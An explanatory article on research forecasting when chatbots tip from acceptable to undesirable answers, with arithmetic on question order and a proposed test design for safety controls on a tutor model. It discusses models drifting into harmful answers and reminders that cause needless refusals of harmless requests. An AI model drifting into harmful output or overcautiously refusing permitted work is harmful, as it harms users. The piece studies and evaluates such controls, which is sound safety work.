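A control could act before a model's first bad answer if a program could predict when that answer will come. In October 2026, several outlets reported that physicists had found a formula for this (e.g. Townsend 2026, *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*). Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University published the work in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

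An earlier paper on the same model, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), describes a competition between kinds of answer. Dot products measure how strongly the conversation so far points towards each kind, and each new answer changes the conversation's direction. The paper's formula gives a tipping point n*, the stage at which undesirable answers take over.

A simplified version shows the idea. Suppose the conversation favours acceptable answers by a margin s, and each acceptable answer reduces the margin by r. Then

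n* = s / r

With a starting margin of s = 6 and a loss of r = 2 per answer, the margin is gone after three acceptable answers. If s is negative at the start, the first answer is bad, and if r is zero or less, the answers never tip from good to bad. A run of good answers therefore doesn't guarantee that the next one will be good, as Huo stresses in Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026).

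The same article describes the test most relevant to timing, in which the team asked the same chatbots one set of questions, about vaccines, harm to people and self-harm, in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other.

Feedback from earlier answers can make the order of questions matter. For example, a conversation might have a score that starts at 0, and the model gives a bad answer whenever the score is positive. Question X adds 2 to the score and question Y subtracts 2, while each bad answer adds 1 and each good answer subtracts 1. If X comes first, the score rises to 2, and the bad answer that follows raises it to 3. Y then lowers it to 1, so the second answer is also bad. If Y comes first, the score falls to −2, and the good answer that follows lowers it to −3. X then raises it only to −1, so the second answer is also good.

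Johnson told the agency that the order of a conversation matters as much as its content. The experiment shows that order can matter a great deal when the questions stay the same, but it does not show that order matters as much as content, which would require a comparison with different questions in the same order. It also varied the order of users' questions rather than the timing of a developer's intervention, although a safety reminder placed before question X might work similarly to asking Y first.

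Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, write that even the newest models still shift to undesirable behaviour, so a reliable forecast would be useful. The evidence for the formula is still limited. The February paper reports that the researchers validated it against multiple AI models. For the published paper, Europa Press reports 18 correct predictions out of 19, on seven public models from three companies. With so few cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 74% to nearly 100%.

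Separate tests on leading commercial chatbots showed the behaviour the formula suggests, but finding a pattern is easier than forecasting the message at which a particular user will start getting undesirable answers. Someone also has to define in advance which answers count as undesirable. The researchers hope that phones will one day have a built-in warning light, mainly for models that run offline, without a company's monitoring. Before relying on one, a developer should check that it beats a simple rule, such as a warning after a fixed number of messages, on conversations that weren't used to develop it. The forecast only covers timing, so the developer still has to choose how to intervene, whether with a reminder, a different model or a steering method such as activation capping.

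### Testing a control before release

For the tutor that can change grades, a test could put the same harmful request into many conversations and vary four things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Earlier exchanges | 0, 1, 5, 20 and 100 |
| What they contain | Maths exercises, a student in distress, or random text |
| Control | None, a neutral message, or a safety reminder of the same length |
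| When to score | The reply with the control, the next reply, and five replies later |

The first row must include 0 and 1, because going from 0 to 1 task made a difference of 66 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It must also go well past 20, where Sun and colleagues stopped and OpenAI's concerns begin. The second row separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its subject. The third includes a neutral message, as in Serval's counting task.

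To score the later replies, the developer should remove the control and put a new harmful request at each point. Some of these conversations should keep the reply written under the control, and others should replace it with the model's reply without the control. If only the first group stays safe, the protection comes from the kept reply, not from anything else the control left behind. For steering, the developer would also have to compare a kept cache with a rebuilt one. Scheduled reminders need their own test because the model may come to depend on them or start to ignore them.

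Tests also need enough different requests. With 400 requests and a safety rate near 50%, the margin of error from the choice of requests is about 5 percentage points either way. Sun and colleagues report much smaller margins, mostly under one point, but these reflect only how much the results changed when they repeated the test with the same requests.

Every condition should also include harmless requests, such as a teacher correcting a grade. Suppose 10 of 10,000 conversations contain a dangerous request, and a reminder raises the number handled safely from 6 to 9. If the reminder also makes the tutor refuse a harmless request in 1% of the other conversations, it prevents 3 harmful actions but causes about 100 needless refusals. That may be justified when the danger is suicide or fraud, but not when it is a rude joke. The developer should also count solved exercises and ask users about the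 tutor's tone, because a tutor that has become cold and stopped using its tools would still get an excellent safety score.
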